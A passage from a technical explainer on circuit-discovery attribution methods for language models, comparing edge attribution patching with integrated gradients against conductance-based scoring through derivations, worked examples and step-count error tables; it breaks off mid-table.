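With five steps, integrated gradients is nearly exact for the attention weight, but it gives more than double the true change when the gradient is concentrated near the clean end.

Papers also differ in which end of the path they leave out. Hanna and colleagues' sum includes the clean input but not the corrupted one. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, who use five steps to score components and neurons in models of up to 4 billion parameters, include the corrupted input and leave out the clean one. So do Wu and colleagues, whose one-step version is therefore gradient-times-input at the corrupted end instead of EAP. The two sums differ by

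[a(1) − a(0)] · [g(0) − g(1)] / K

With five steps in the first row of the table, Hanna and colleagues' sum gives 0.8 and the other sum gives 1.2, so scores from two papers that both report EAP-IG with five steps may differ noticeably. The difference is a fortieth as large with 200 steps, which Wu and colleagues use for GPT-2 and Pythia models.

Since so few steps were enough, Hanna and colleagues also tried leaving out the middle of the path altogether. At Nanda's suggestion, they averaged only the clean and corrupted gradients:

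[a(1) − a(0)] · ½ [g(0) + g(1)]

This method differs from two-step EAP-IG, which uses the clean input and the midpoint. This method takes as much compute as six forward passes, compared with 16 for five-step EAP-IG. Across six tasks, five-step EAP-IG beat it only on subject–verb agreement, while two-step EAP-IG did worse than both.

Averaging the gradients at the two endpoints gives the exact integrated gradients score when the gradient changes at a steady rate, as in the product of two inputs. It fails when the gradient is near zero at both ends, as in the last row of the table and in the indirect-object edge that Zhang, Dong and colleagues measured. Yet EAP-IG did not beat the endpoint average on indirect object identification, so missing such edges seems to have done little harm there. The step-count test covered three tasks but not subject–verb agreement, the only task on which gradients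 from the middle of the path clearly helped. The evidence that three or five steps are enough therefore comes from tasks on which those gradients may have mattered least.

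## How does conductance score an edge?

We compute an edge's conductance by multiplying the gradient at each step of the path by the change in activation over that step, then adding up the products. Integrated gradients uses the same path and gradients, but multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation. Multiplying each gradient by its own step's change restores completeness inside the model and requires no extra passes.

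### Dividing an input's score among hidden units

Dhamdhere and colleagues began with the integrated-gradients score of a single input and worked out how much of it passes through a given hidden unit. An input x_i can affect M only through the units of the next hidden layer. By the chain rule, its gradient is therefore a sum with one term for each unit:

∂M/∂x_i = Σ_j (∂M/∂a_j) × (∂a_j/∂x_i)

Putting just one of these terms into the integrated-gradients formula gives the conductance of unit a for input i:

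Cond_i(a) = (x1 − x0)_i × ∫ (∂M/∂a) × (∂a/∂x_i) dα

The factor (x1 − x0)_i is how far input coordinate i moves. The derivative ∂a/∂x_i measures how strongly the unit responds to that coordinate, and ∂M/∂a measures how strongly the output responds to the unit. The score is zero if the unit doesn't respond to the input or the output doesn't respond to the unit.

These values form a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit in the layer. Each row adds up to the integrated-gradients score of its input. Each column adds up to the total conductance of its unit:

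Cond(a) = Σ_i (x1 − x0)_i × ∫ (∂M/∂a) × (∂a/∂x_i) dα

Single entries of the table help explain what a unit does. In a network that classifies the sentiment of reviews, Dhamdhere and colleagues looked for units through which the words "not good" affected the output, and found three. They then ran about 4,000 other sentences through the network. These units had high conductance mostly in sentences with negation or weakened praise, with some errors. Circuit discovery needs the column totals, which measure each unit's importance.

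In the earlier example with a = x² and M = a², integrated gradients gave the hidden activation a score of ⅔, although all the change in M passes through it. Its conductance is ∫ 2x² × 2x dx = 1, which equals the full change in M.

### The chain-rule shortcut

The formula was hard to compute at first. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to add their own gradient operations to TensorFlow, and this implementation scaled so poorly that they limited one experiment to 100 images.

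The factor ∂a/∂x_i is difficult to compute. A single backward pass gives ∂M/∂a for every unit because M is one number, but ordinary backpropagation needs a separate pass for each unit to get its gradient with respect to the inputs. Lundstrom and colleagues suspect that this is why the calculation takes a lot of compute in standard software. In GPT-2 small, each of the 156 heads and MLPs outputs a vector with 768 entries, so the table would require 119,808 backward passes for every token position, at every step of the path.

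Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the column totals do not require the table. Their derivation has four steps:

1. On a straight path, x_i moves at the constant rate (x1 − x0)_i, so we can replace this factor with dx_i/dα and move it inside the integral:

   Cond(a) = Σ_i ∫ (∂M/∂a) × (∂a/∂x_i) × (dx_i/dα) dα

2. The sum of the integrals is the integral of the sum:

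   Cond(a) = ∫ Σ_i (∂M/∂a) × (∂a/∂x_i) × (dx_i/dα) dα

3. The factor ∂M/∂a is the same for every input, so it can come out of the sum. In the notation used here, it is g(α):

   Cond(a) = ∫ g(α) × [Σ_i (∂a/∂x_i) × (dx_i/dα)] dα

4. By the chain rule, the bracket is the rate at which a changes as the whole input moves along the path:

   Cond(a) = ∫ g(α) × (da/dα) dα

The formula no longer contains a derivative with respect to a single input. A program can estimate da/dα by running the model at two nearby points on the path and subtracting one activation from the other. It does this for all units at once, using forward passes it already needs for the gradients.

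The shortcut does not compute the separate entries of the table, which show how much each input contributes through a unit. Lundstrom and colleagues recover part of this information with extra forward passes. At each step they move only a chosen region of the input, such as one traffic light in a photograph, and multiply the resulting change in the unit by the same gradient.

### Why the hidden path should bend

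The last line of the derivation is also an integral of gradients along a path, but this path runs through the space of hidden activations. The activations follow it as the input moves in a straight line. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that an activation may rise and then fall again along this path.

A simpler choice would be to treat the hidden layer as the input and integrate along a straight line between its corrupted and clean activations, as some variants of EAP-IG do. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue against this with an example. The output is again the product of two inputs, x_1 and x_2, each with an integrated-gradients score of ½, but there is now a hidden layer with y_1 = x_1² and y_2 = x_2. Each hidden unit depends on only one input, so it should get the same score as that input. Conductance gives both units ½, but the straight line through the hidden layer gives ⅓ to y_1 and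 ⅔ to y_2. (The paper prints ⅔ for y_1 because it omits a factor of ½ from the gradient, but the corrected score still differs from ½.)

Partition consistency is the requirement that these scores match. More generally, if a group of hidden units depends only on a certain group of inputs, the two groups should have the same total score. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that, when integrated gradients scores the inputs, no single hidden path chosen without regard to the layers below can always satisfy partition consistency. Conductance does satisfy it, though they do not prove that it is the only method that does. They call its path "arguably the most natural" choice.

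### From hidden units to edges

Wu and colleagues turned conductance into a circuit-discovery method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP). The activation on an edge is a vector, so they compute the conductance of each entry and add the results. This is the same as taking a dot product at every point of the path:

Cond(edge) = ∫ g(α) · (da/dα) dα

As before, g(α) is the gradient at the receiving component's input. The score sums the contributions of the vector's entries, so an edge scores zero if one entry contributes 0.3, another contributes −0.3, and the rest contribute nothing. Summing makes the score suitable for comparison with activation patching, which replaces the whole vector at once.

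Just as edges into the same receiving point share g(α), edges from the same sender share da/dα.

With K steps, the integral becomes

Cond(edge) ≈ Σ g(k/K) · [a((k+1)/K) − a(k/K)], for k = 0, …, K − 1

This version, from Wu and colleagues, takes the gradient at the start of each step, while Shrikumar and colleagues take it at the end. With one step, the two versions are gradient-times-input at the corrupted end and EAP, respectively, as with integrated gradients. The two formulas converge as K grows.

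For one pair of prompts, the calculation for all edges is:

```
set score[s, r] = 0 for every edge from sender s to receiving point r
run the model on x(0)
A = the outputs of all senders
G = the gradients of M at all receiving points

for k = 1 to K:
    run the model on the blend x(k/K)
    B = the outputs of all senders
    for every edge from s to r:
        score[s, r] = score[s, r] + G[r] · (B[s] − A[s])
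    A = B
    if k < K:
        G = the gradients of M at all receiving points
```

The dot product sums over every vector entry and every token position, and the inner loop can run as a matrix multiplication. CEAP then averages the scores over many pairs of prompts and selects edges with the greedy procedure of Hanna and colleagues. It differs from EAP-IG only in how it scores edges.

### Compute and memory

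The algorithm makes K + 1 forward passes and K backward passes, the same as EAP-IG. Wu and colleagues describe the two methods as equally efficient.

This count leaves out the matrix multiplication. EAP-IG can add up the gradients and multiply them by the total activation change once, at the end. Conductance has to multiply at every step because each gradient has its own activation change. A forward pass takes roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token. By that measure, scoring the edges of GPT-2 small takes about a fifth as much arithmetic as a forward pass, which adds little to each step. But the number of edges grows faster than the number of parameters. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and about 2.2 million edges, and scoring them takes more than twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. With 200 steps, this would raise the total for conductance by about 80%.

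Memory use need not grow with the number of steps, because the algorithm keeps only the activations from the current and previous steps, one set of gradients, and the running scores. The forward passes already produce these activations. For GPT-2 small in 32-bit numbers, storing two sets of sender outputs takes about 1 megabyte per token, while storing all 201 sets before scoring would take about 97 megabytes.

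### Completeness over a cut

The conductance scores of the edges in any cut provably add up to the total change in the metric. A cut is a set of edges that every route from the embeddings to the output crosses exactly once.

Everything that reaches the output from the embeddings passes through the cut, so the activations on its edges determine M. Changing one of these activations leaves the others as they are, because no route crosses the cut a second time. The gradient of M with respect to each activation, with the others fixed, is therefore the usual edge gradient g_e(α). By the chain rule,

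dM/dα = Σ_e g_e(α) · (da_e/dα)

where the sum runs over the edges e in the cut. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

M(x1) − M(x0) = Σ_e Cond(e)

In GPT-2 small, the 445 edges that leave the embeddings form a cut, and so do the 157 edges that enter the final output. A third cut consists of the 17,617 edges that go from the embeddings or the first six layers to the last six layers or the output. For subject–verb agreement, the average conductance scores in each cut add up to 0.32, and the average change in the metric is also 0.32. With integrated gradients, the scores are guaranteed to add up to the change in the metric only for the embedding edges.

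A set of edges can block every route without being a cut. For example, in a model with one attention head followed by one MLP, where the head's inputs count as a single edge, the edges from the embedding to the head, from the embedding to the output and from the MLP to the output together block every route. But the route through the head and then the MLP crosses this set twice, so the sum over the set counts that route's contribution twice and generally differs from the change in M.

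Cuts also explain why Dhamdhere and colleagues describe conductance as a flow. If two cuts differ only in whether they pass just before or just after one component, they have equal totals and share all their edges except those that enter or leave that component. The edges into the component must therefore have the same total score as the edges out of it, much as the current into an electrical junction equals the current out. For an attention head, the incoming total includes its query, key and value edges.

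Wu and colleagues use the term "partition consistency" for completeness over a cut, and credit it to the conductance paper. In that paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues use the term only for the matching of groups of units with groups of inputs. They use "completeness" for the rule that a layer's scores add up to the total change.

### The total as a check on the number of steps

Suppose a cut has only two edges, with single-number activations a = x² and b = x, and M is their product. As x goes from 0 to 1, so does M. The gradient with respect to a is b, and the gradient with respect to b is a. The exact scores are

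Cond(a) = ∫ x × 2x dx = ⅔

Cond(b) = ∫ x² × 1 dx = ⅓

and they add up to 1. Integrated gradients gives ½ and ⅓, which add up to only ⅚ even with exact integrals. As in the earlier product of two inputs, neither score matches the patching effect, which is 1 for each edge.

| Calculation | Score of a | Score of b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| 5 steps, gradient at the start of each | 0.560 | 0.240 | 0.800 |
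| 5 steps, gradient at the end of each | 0.760 | 0.440 | 1.200 |
| 5 steps, average of start and end | 0.660 | 0.340 | 1.000 |
| 200 steps, gradient at the start of each | 0.664 | 0.331 | 0.995 |

The total misses the true change by 20% with five steps, which shows that K is too small, and by 0.5% with 200 steps. The check takes almost no extra compute, because M(x0) and M(x1) come from runs that the method already includes. It also works at every depth, so a researcher can compare the totals at all 13 cuts before, between and after GPT-2 small's layers with the same true change.

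The individual scores can be wrong even when their total is correct. Averaging the gradients at the start and end of each step gives a total of exactly 1 here, but one score is slightly too high and the other is too low by the same amount. With thousands of edges in a cut, larger errors could cancel in the same way. A safer test is to double K and see whether the scores or their ranking change.

Captum, a standard open-source library for interpreting neural networks, includes the check for whole layers. The conductance function in its *Layer Attribution* uses 50 steps by default and can return the difference between the total score and the actual change in output.

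### Where the model jumps

Conductance can miss part of an edge's influence if the model contains a jump, where a tiny change in an activation causes a sudden change in the output. Kinks, such as the one in a ReLU, don't cause this problem because the output stays continuous.

A top-k activation function keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes its output jump. Suppose k is 1, and let M be the value of activation u after the function is applied. As the input moves along the path, u rises from 0 to 1 while the only other activation stays at 0.6. M is 0 until u exceeds 0.6, then jumps to 0.6 and rises smoothly to 1. The gradient of M with respect to u is 0 before the jump and 1 after it, so the conductance of u is only 0.4. Conductance misses the other 0.6 of the change in M because it happens at the jump, where the gradient is undefined, and using more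 steps does not recover it.

When the top-k function's output jumps, so does the activation of an edge just after it. The discrete formula counts this jump as an ordinary activation change, so the edge gets the full score of 1. Cuts before and after the function therefore have different totals. If a total still differs from the change in M when K is very large, a jump is a likely cause.

The functions inside GPT-2 and Pythia are continuous, so this limit does not affect scores for those models. It could affect mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token to the few subnetworks that a routing function rates highest, so a small change in the ratings can switch a token to a different subnetwork.

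Wu and colleagues acknowledged the problem but used CEAP on small code-writing transformers with top-k functions. Their circuits contained about 5.2% of the edges. On a task that requires closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, four such models had unfaithfulness between 0.014 and 0.027, compared with 0.0025 for a model with equally sparse weights but no top-k function. On a task about Python's "else" and "elif", the same four models had values between 0.0006 and 0.010, compared with 0.0034 for the model without the function. All these values are low, so the missed jumps did not prevent CEAP from finding circuits that reproduce the behaviour. Some individual edges may still have scores that are much too small.

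## When is integrated gradients a good approximation to conductance?

Integrated gradients is close to conductance when the activation on an edge changes at a nearly constant rate along the path, or when the gradient barely changes. The difference between the two scores equals the covariance between the gradient and the activation's rate of change along the path, so it is large only when both vary and are correlated.

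### Two weighted sums of the same gradients

With K steps, and with the gradient at the start of each step, the two scores are

EAP-IG ≈ Σ g(k/K) · [a(1) − a(0)] / K

Conductance ≈ Σ g(k/K) · [a((k+1)/K) − a(k/K)]

where both sums run from k = 0 to K − 1. The gradients are the same in both, and the weights add up to the same total, a(1) − a(0). Integrated gradients divides this total evenly among the gradients. Conductance weights each gradient by the change in activation that actually occurs over that step.

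Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 10 in steps of 1, 1, 1 and 7, and the gradients at the start of these steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. Integrated gradients weights each gradient by 2.5 and gives a score of 2.0. Conductance weights each gradient by the size of its step, so the last gradient gets a weight of 7 and the score is 3.8. If the large gradient came first instead, integrated gradients would still give 2.0, because it doesn't depend on the order of the gradients, but conductance would give 1.4.

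Wu and colleagues use this comparison to argue for conductance. A gradient measures how M responds when the activation is near a particular value, so it should be weighted by how far the activation moves near that value. They conclude that integrated gradients approximates conductance, and they think this explains why EAP-IG works as well as it does.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reached the same view a few months earlier. They call the path integral in EAP-IG "misspecified", but a reasonable approximation to conductance if the activation changes by roughly the same amount at each step. The two are easy to confuse. For example, the paper's integral for conductance replaces the activation with a straight line between its endpoints, which, taken literally, gives the integrated-gradients score. The discrete sum on the next line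 correctly uses the activation's actual changes.

Both arguments are qualitative. A short derivation gives the exact size of the error.

### The gap is a covariance

Pick α at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An integral over the path is then simply an average. Write v(α) for da/dα, the activation's rate of change. Its average is a(1) − a(0), because the path has length 1. With bars for averages over the path,

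Conductance = average of g · v

EAP-IG = ḡ · v̄

Conductance is the average of a product, and integrated gradients is the product of two averages. To compare them, split each quantity into its average and its deviation from that average:

g = ḡ + (g − ḡ)

v = v̄ + (v − v̄)

Multiplying these out gives four products. Two of them contain only one deviation, and they average to zero because deviations from an average always do. This leaves

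Conductance = ḡ · v̄ + average of (g − ḡ) · (v − v̄)

The last term is the covariance of g and v, so

Conductance − EAP-IG = Cov(g, v)

For an activation with many entries, the dot product sums the covariances of the individual entries. Integrated gradients is lower than conductance when this sum is positive and higher when it is negative.

The same algebra applies to the K-step sums, with averages over the steps. In the example above, the gradients deviate from their average by −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.3, and the steps deviate from theirs by −1.5, −1.5, −1.5 and 4.5. The products of these deviations sum to 1.8, which is the difference between 3.8 and 2.0.

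The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the size of the gap:

|Conductance − EAP-IG| ≤ sd(g) × sd(v)

Here sd is the standard deviation along the path. For a vector, it is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean vector. If either standard deviation is small, the gap must be small relative to the other.

Because edges share gradients and rates of change, bounding the gap for every edge in GPT-2 small takes only 602 standard deviations, one for each receiving point and each sender. The bound may be very loose, since two deviations in a space with hundreds of dimensions can both be large and still have a dot product near zero. A researcher can instead compute the gap directly with some extra arithmetic, because the runs that produce one score also produce the other.

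Circuit discovery averages scores over many prompts, and the gap between an edge's two average scores is its average covariance. Wu and colleagues call EAP-IG a "noisy version of CEAP". That description fits an edge whose covariance is positive on some prompts and negative on others, because the errors partly cancel. If, on nearly every prompt, an edge's activation changes fastest where its gradient is highest, integrated gradients will systematically underestimate its conductance, and adding more prompts won't remove the error.

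### When the scores are equal

The covariance is zero if the gradient is constant along the path. In that case, gradient-times-input also gives the same score, whichever endpoint it uses. The gradient is nearly constant for the 157 edges into GPT-2 small's final output when the metric is a difference in logits. The model turns the residual stream into logits with a fixed matrix, so only the layer normalisation before that matrix makes the gradient vary. If the metric is based on probabilities, the softmax also makes the gradient vary.

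The covariance is also zero if the activation changes at a constant rate, however much the gradient varies. This holds for the 445 edges that leave the embeddings, because the method moves the embeddings in a straight line. Integrated gradients and conductance give these edges the same score for any number of steps if both take the gradient at the same end of each step.

An earlier example contains both cases. Its output is the product of two inputs, x_1 and x_2, and its hidden layer is y_1 = x_1² and y_2 = x_2. As both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, y_1 grows at an increasing rate, but the gradient with respect to it stays at ½. The gradient with respect to y_2 rises from 0 to 1, but y_2 grows at a constant rate. Integrated gradients along the input path therefore gives each unit ½, the same as conductance.

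The covariance can be zero even if the activation's rate of change and the gradient both vary along the path. For example, if the rate of change increases linearly while the gradient rises to a peak halfway along the path and falls back symmetrically, the contributions from the two halves cancel.

### Straight paths in activation space

We can also make the activation move at a constant rate by moving it directly. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) did this while searching for circuits in Pythia-70M. The nodes of these circuits are features. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts the features by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

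To score a node, they run the model on the clean input but set the node's activation to a blend of its corrupted and clean values:

ã(t) = a(0) + t[a(1) − a(0)]

With g̃(t) for the gradient in that run, the score is

activation-space IG = [a(1) − a(0)] · (1/K) Σ g̃(k/K), for k = 0, …, K − 1

They use K = 10. (The paper prints the sum without the factor 1/K. Leaving it out would multiply every score by ten but would not change the ranking.)

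On this path the activation's rate of change is constant, so the covariance is zero and integrated gradients equals conductance. But this is conductance along a different path, because a hidden activation usually doesn't move in a straight line when the embeddings do. Sarpong and Commey state the general principle that two paths with the same endpoints distribute the same total but can divide it differently.

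In the earlier example, where M = ab, a = x² and b = x, conductance along the input path is ⅔ for a and ⅓ for b. Integrated gradients along the same path gives ½ and ⅓, which differ from conductance by the covariances, ⅙ for a and 0 for b. Integrated gradients along a straight line in the space of a and b gives ½ and ½. The conductance scores and the straight-line scores both add up to 1, the total change in M, so we can't choose between them by completeness alone.

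#### What the straight path measures

If activation-space integrated gradients moves only one activation and the rest of the clean run responds to the change, the exact integral equals the full change in M from patching that activation, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. But calculating it takes K forward and backward passes, compared with a single forward pass for patching.

Integrated gradients saves compute only when it moves many activations together. Its scores then add up to the effect of patching the whole group, and each score is a share of that joint effect. A reader of Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post that recommends integrated gradients for measuring interactions between features in adjacent layers, asks in the comments whether the method is strictly slower than replacing an activation with its baseline value. The answer is that it is slower for a single interaction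 but can be faster for all the interactions between two layers. Replacement needs a number of passes proportional to the square of the layer's width, while integrated gradients needs a number proportional to the width times K.

A researcher can move activations together only if none of them depends on another, because fixing the value of a later activation would block part of the effect of an earlier one. Heads in the same layer don't depend on each other, but an MLP depends on the heads before it. The method therefore needs K forward and backward passes for each group of components that run in parallel.

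GPT-2 small has 25 such groups: the embeddings, 12 layers of attention heads and 12 MLPs. Five steps per group require 125 forward and backward passes, compared with five for EAP-IG. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, 200 steps per group require the equivalent of about 15,000 forward passes. That is nearly half the number needed to patch all 32,491 edges separately, although starting each run at the altered layer would reduce the compute.

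Marks and colleagues accepted the extra computation for integrated gradients because their model was small. They found that gradient-times-input was accurate for most features but underestimated the effects of features in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients were much more accurate. For the connections between features, they used only gradients at the clean input.

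#### Versions for edges

Hanna and colleagues adapted the method to edges by moving a sender's output in a straight line and averaging the gradient at each receiver. For edges that leave the embeddings, this is identical to EAP-IG. Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, the adapted method and EAP-IG found about equally faithful circuits, but the adapted method took far more compute.

Arora and colleagues reproduce results for Llama 3.1 from the MIB benchmark, and these vary more across tasks. The benchmark measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower scores are better. The two versions nearly tied on indirect object identification, arithmetic and a simple multiple-choice task. EAP-IG did better on two sets of science questions, scoring 0.11 and 0.22 against 0.30 and 0.37 for the activation-space version. These scores are for whole circuits, so they don't show which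 version was closer to conductance for individual edges.

Hanna and colleagues also tested a faster version from the code of AutoCircuit, a circuit-discovery library. It moves all the senders in a single run, setting each sender's output to a blend of its corrupted value and its current value. The current value already reflects the blending in earlier layers, so the activation doesn't move in a straight line and the covariance need not be zero. EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than this version on every task except indirect object identification.

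Software documentation doesn't always distinguish these paths. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, recommends EAP-IG as the default and describes it as integrating along a straight line between activations, with guaranteed completeness. That description fits the activation-space version, which the toolkit lists separately as a research option. Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG interpolates the embeddings, and completeness isn't guaranteed for its scores on deeper edges.

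A straight path is easier to justify when it covers only one operation. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses integrated gradients to divide a single attention weight among the components that contribute to it. The path scales all the raw attention values together, from zero to their actual size. Each component's contribution grows at a constant rate, so its integrated gradients score is also its conductance along this path. Only the softmax lies between the raw values and the weight, so no other part of the model has to run on interpolated values.

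#### The argument for a straight path

Apollo Research argues that attribution inside a network should use a straight path because the choice of coordinates in a hidden layer is often arbitrary. A researcher can rotate the coordinates so that the whole difference between baseline and activation lies along one axis. The post proposes that this coordinate should then receive the entire score, and that coordinates with no difference should receive zero. Among path methods that move steadily from baseline to activation, only the straight line always satisfies this requirement. (The post's claim that integrated gradients is the only method satisfying all its axioms also relies on the theorem about path methods that Lundstrom and colleagues showed to need an extra axiom.)

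Conductance can violate the requirement when an activation moves away and comes back while the gradient varies. Let y_1 = x and y_2 = 4x(1 − x), with M = y_1y_2. As x goes from 0 to 1, y_2 rises to 1 and returns to 0, so it has the same value at both ends. The three methods give:

| Score | y_1 | y_2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance along the input path | ⅔ | −⅔ | 0 |
| Integrated gradients along the input path | ⅔ | 0 | ⅔ |
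| Integrated gradients along a straight line through y_1 and y_2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

M is 0 at both ends, and patching either activation in the clean run leaves it at 0. The straight path in activation space is the only one that correctly gives both patching effects as 0.

The argument against a straight path through the hidden activations is that it can violate Dhamdhere and colleagues' partition consistency, as the example with x_1² showed. The two principles therefore conflict. Apollo Research is interested in how one layer affects the next, so it has no input path to follow. But circuit discovery starts from two prompts, and a path between their embeddings determines how all the activations change together.

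### Where the gap is large

The gap between integrated gradients and conductance is largest when the activation changes mostly where the gradient is unusually high or low. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 entirely within the middle fifth of the path, so its rate of change is 5 there and 0 elsewhere. If the gradient is 1 in the middle fifth and 0 elsewhere, conductance is 1, because the activation changes only where it affects M. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient of 0.2 by the total change of 1, which gives 0.2.

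If the gradient is instead 0 in the middle fifth and 1 elsewhere, the activation changes only where the gradient is 0, so conductance is 0. But the average gradient and the integrated-gradients score are both 0.8. The covariance is 0.8 in the first case and −0.8 in the second. The standard deviations are 0.4 for the gradient and 2 for the rate of change, so in both cases the covariance has the largest magnitude the bound allows.

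Gradual changes produce smaller gaps. When the gradient rises, integrated gradients is too low if the activation speeds up, as with a = x² and M = a², and too high if the activation slows down. For example, with a = 2x − x² and M = a², the activation goes from 0 to 1 but covers most of that distance early. The average gradient is 4/3, so integrated gradients gives 4/3, while conductance is still 1.

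In a transformer, an attention head that switches almost completely from one position to another can make the activation on its outgoing edges change unevenly. In the earlier example, the head's attention weight rises from 0.01 to 0.99 as its raw attention value changes at a constant rate, and about 44% of that rise occurs in the middle fifth of the path. Integrated gradients still scored the edge into this head correctly, because the raw value changed at a constant rate.

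The problem appears when this head's weight determines the raw value of a second head, whose weight M also switches from 0.01 to 0.99. The second head is most sensitive halfway through its own switch, which is also where the first head's weight changes fastest. Conductance gives the edge between them a score of 0.98, the full change in M, while integrated gradients gives it only about 0.53.

This example suggests that integrated gradients may undervalue connections between heads that switch at the same point on the path, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real models. If the first head switches early and the second head's sensitivity peaks later because of other inputs, the covariance can be negative, and integrated gradients can overvalue the connection.

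### The error from using few steps

The covariance describes the gap between the exact integrals. In practice, the scores approximate these integrals with a finite number of steps. With few steps, the numerical error can be as large as the gap between the methods.

In the earlier example, where a = α² and M = a², the exact scores were 1 for conductance and ⅔ for integrated gradients. The gap of ⅓ is the covariance between the gradient, 2α², and the activation's rate of change, 2α. Their standard deviations are about 0.596 and 0.577, so the bound, which is their product, is about 0.344, slightly above the actual gap. Gradient-times-input gives 0 if the gradient is taken at the corrupted end and 2 if it is taken at the clean end.

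With four steps, a program has the following values to work with:

| Step | Change in activation | Gradient at the start | Gradient at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3125 | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | 1.125 | 2 |

Multiplying each change by the gradient at the start of its step and adding the products gives a conductance of 0.672. Using the gradient at the end of each step gives 1.328. The total change is 1, so the integrated gradients score is the average gradient, which is 0.4375 with the gradients at the start of the steps and 0.9375 with those at the end.

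The trapezoidal rule averages the gradients at the two ends of each step. It needs one more backward pass than the one-sided sums, because it uses the gradients at both ends of the path. The next table compares all three rules.

| Steps | Conductance, start | Conductance, end | Conductance, trapezoid | IG, start | IG, end | IG, trapezoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
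| 4 | 0.672 | 1.328 | 1 | 0.4375 | 0.9375 | 0.6875 |
| 5 | 0.736 | 1.264 | 1 | 0.480 | 0.880 | 0.680 |
| 10 | 0.867 | 1.133 | 1 | 0.570 | 0.770 | 0.670 |
| 200 | 0.993 | 1.007 | 1 | 0.662 | 0.672 | 0.667 |
| Exact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

With four steps, the one-sided conductance sums are off by 0.328, almost as much as the 0.333 difference between the exact scores of the two methods. Errors this large can make one method look like the other. Four-step conductance using gradients from the start of each step gives 0.672, close to the exact integrated-gradients score. Four-step integrated gradients using gradients from the end of each step gives 0.9375, which is closer to the exact conductance than either one-sided conductance sum.

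A comparison between the methods is therefore meaningful only if both use the same number of steps and the same rule. The integrated-gradients score here would be 0.880 with Hanna and colleagues' usual settings (five steps with ending gradients) and 0.662 with Wu and colleagues' settings (200 steps with starting gradients). This difference of 0.218 comes entirely from the numerical settings and is about two-thirds of the true gap between integrated gradients and conductance.

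In this example, a one-sided conductance sum with K steps has an error of roughly 4/(3K). The error is about a tenth of the gap at 40 steps and a fiftieth at 200. Numerical error should therefore matter much less in Wu and colleagues' comparison than it would with five steps, although an edge that changes abruptly would need more steps than this smooth example.

The trapezoidal rule gives the exact conductance at every step count in the table, but only because the gradient here is a linear function of the activation. Its error for integrated gradients in this example is 1/(3K²), which shrinks much faster than the errors of the one-sided rules as K grows. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses the trapezoidal rule with 64 steps for its attention scores.

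With one step, integrated gradients and conductance are always identical, because the only step in activation is the total change, a(1) − a(0). Both scores are gradient-times-input at the corrupted end if they use the starting gradient, and at the clean end if they use the ending gradient. The trapezoidal rule multiplies the total change by the average of the two endpoint gradients, the baseline Nanda suggested to Hanna and colleagues.

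Software may not follow the endpoint convention in Hanna and colleagues' formula. Arora and colleagues report that one-step EAP-IG in the MIB benchmark takes the gradient on the corrupted input instead of the clean one. In the example above, that choice changes the one-step score from 2 to 0.

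## Do the scores predict the effect of patching an edge?

Conductance equals the patching effect exactly when the metric is a sum of separate branches, while integrated gradients can rank two such branches in the wrong order. But most edges in a transformer interact with other edges before they affect the output, and either score can misrank those edges. In some experiments on real networks, a single gradient at the clean input agreed with patching better than a score based on a whole path did.

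### Sums of separate branches

Wu and colleagues base their case for conductance on a property they call additive order preservation. It concerns metrics of the form

M = f_1(y_1) + f_2(y_2) + … + f_n(y_n)

Each y_b is the activation on one branch, and each function f_b depends on that activation alone. Patching branch b changes only the term f_b, so the patching effect is

P_b = f_b(y_b(1)) − f_b(y_b(0))

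A score has the property if, of any two branches, the one with the larger absolute patching effect always gets the larger absolute score. Circuit discovery picks edges by absolute score, so with such a score it would rank the branch with the larger effect higher.

Conductance has the property because it equals P_b. No other term contains y_b, so the gradient of M with respect to y_b is just the gradient of f_b. The conductance of the branch is therefore

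Cond(y_b) = ∫ ∇f_b(y_b(α)) · (dy_b/dα) dα

By the chain rule, the expression inside the integral is the rate at which f_b changes along the path. Integrating it from 0 to 1 gives the total change in f_b, which is P_b. The proof works for activations with any number of entries, and the score matches P_b in both sign and size.

This equality is more useful than the order alone because circuit discovery averages scores over many prompts. Wu and colleagues point out that the square of conductance would also preserve the order, although squared scores no longer add up to the change in the metric. But averaging the squares can reverse the order. Suppose one edge has an effect of 1 on the first prompt and −1 on the second, while another has an effect of 0.5 on both. The average effects are 0 and 0.5, and so are the average conductances, but the average squares are 1 and 0.25.

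The proof assumes that f_b has no jumps. In the earlier top-k example, conductance gives an activation a score of 0.4, but patching it changes M by 1. A separate smooth branch with a patching effect of 0.5 would outrank that activation.

Activation-space integrated gradients also has the property. It integrates along a straight line through activation space, and it gives the same result as conductance because the integral depends only on where y_b starts and ends. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish between the two scores. EAP-IG lacks the property because it takes gradients along the activation's actual path but multiplies them by steps along a straight line.

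### How integrated gradients reverses the order

To show that integrated gradients lacks the property, Wu and colleagues construct a metric with two branches. The input x goes from 0 to 3. The first branch has three stretches:

| Stretch of x | Change in y_1 | Gradient with respect to y_1 | Change in M through y_1 |
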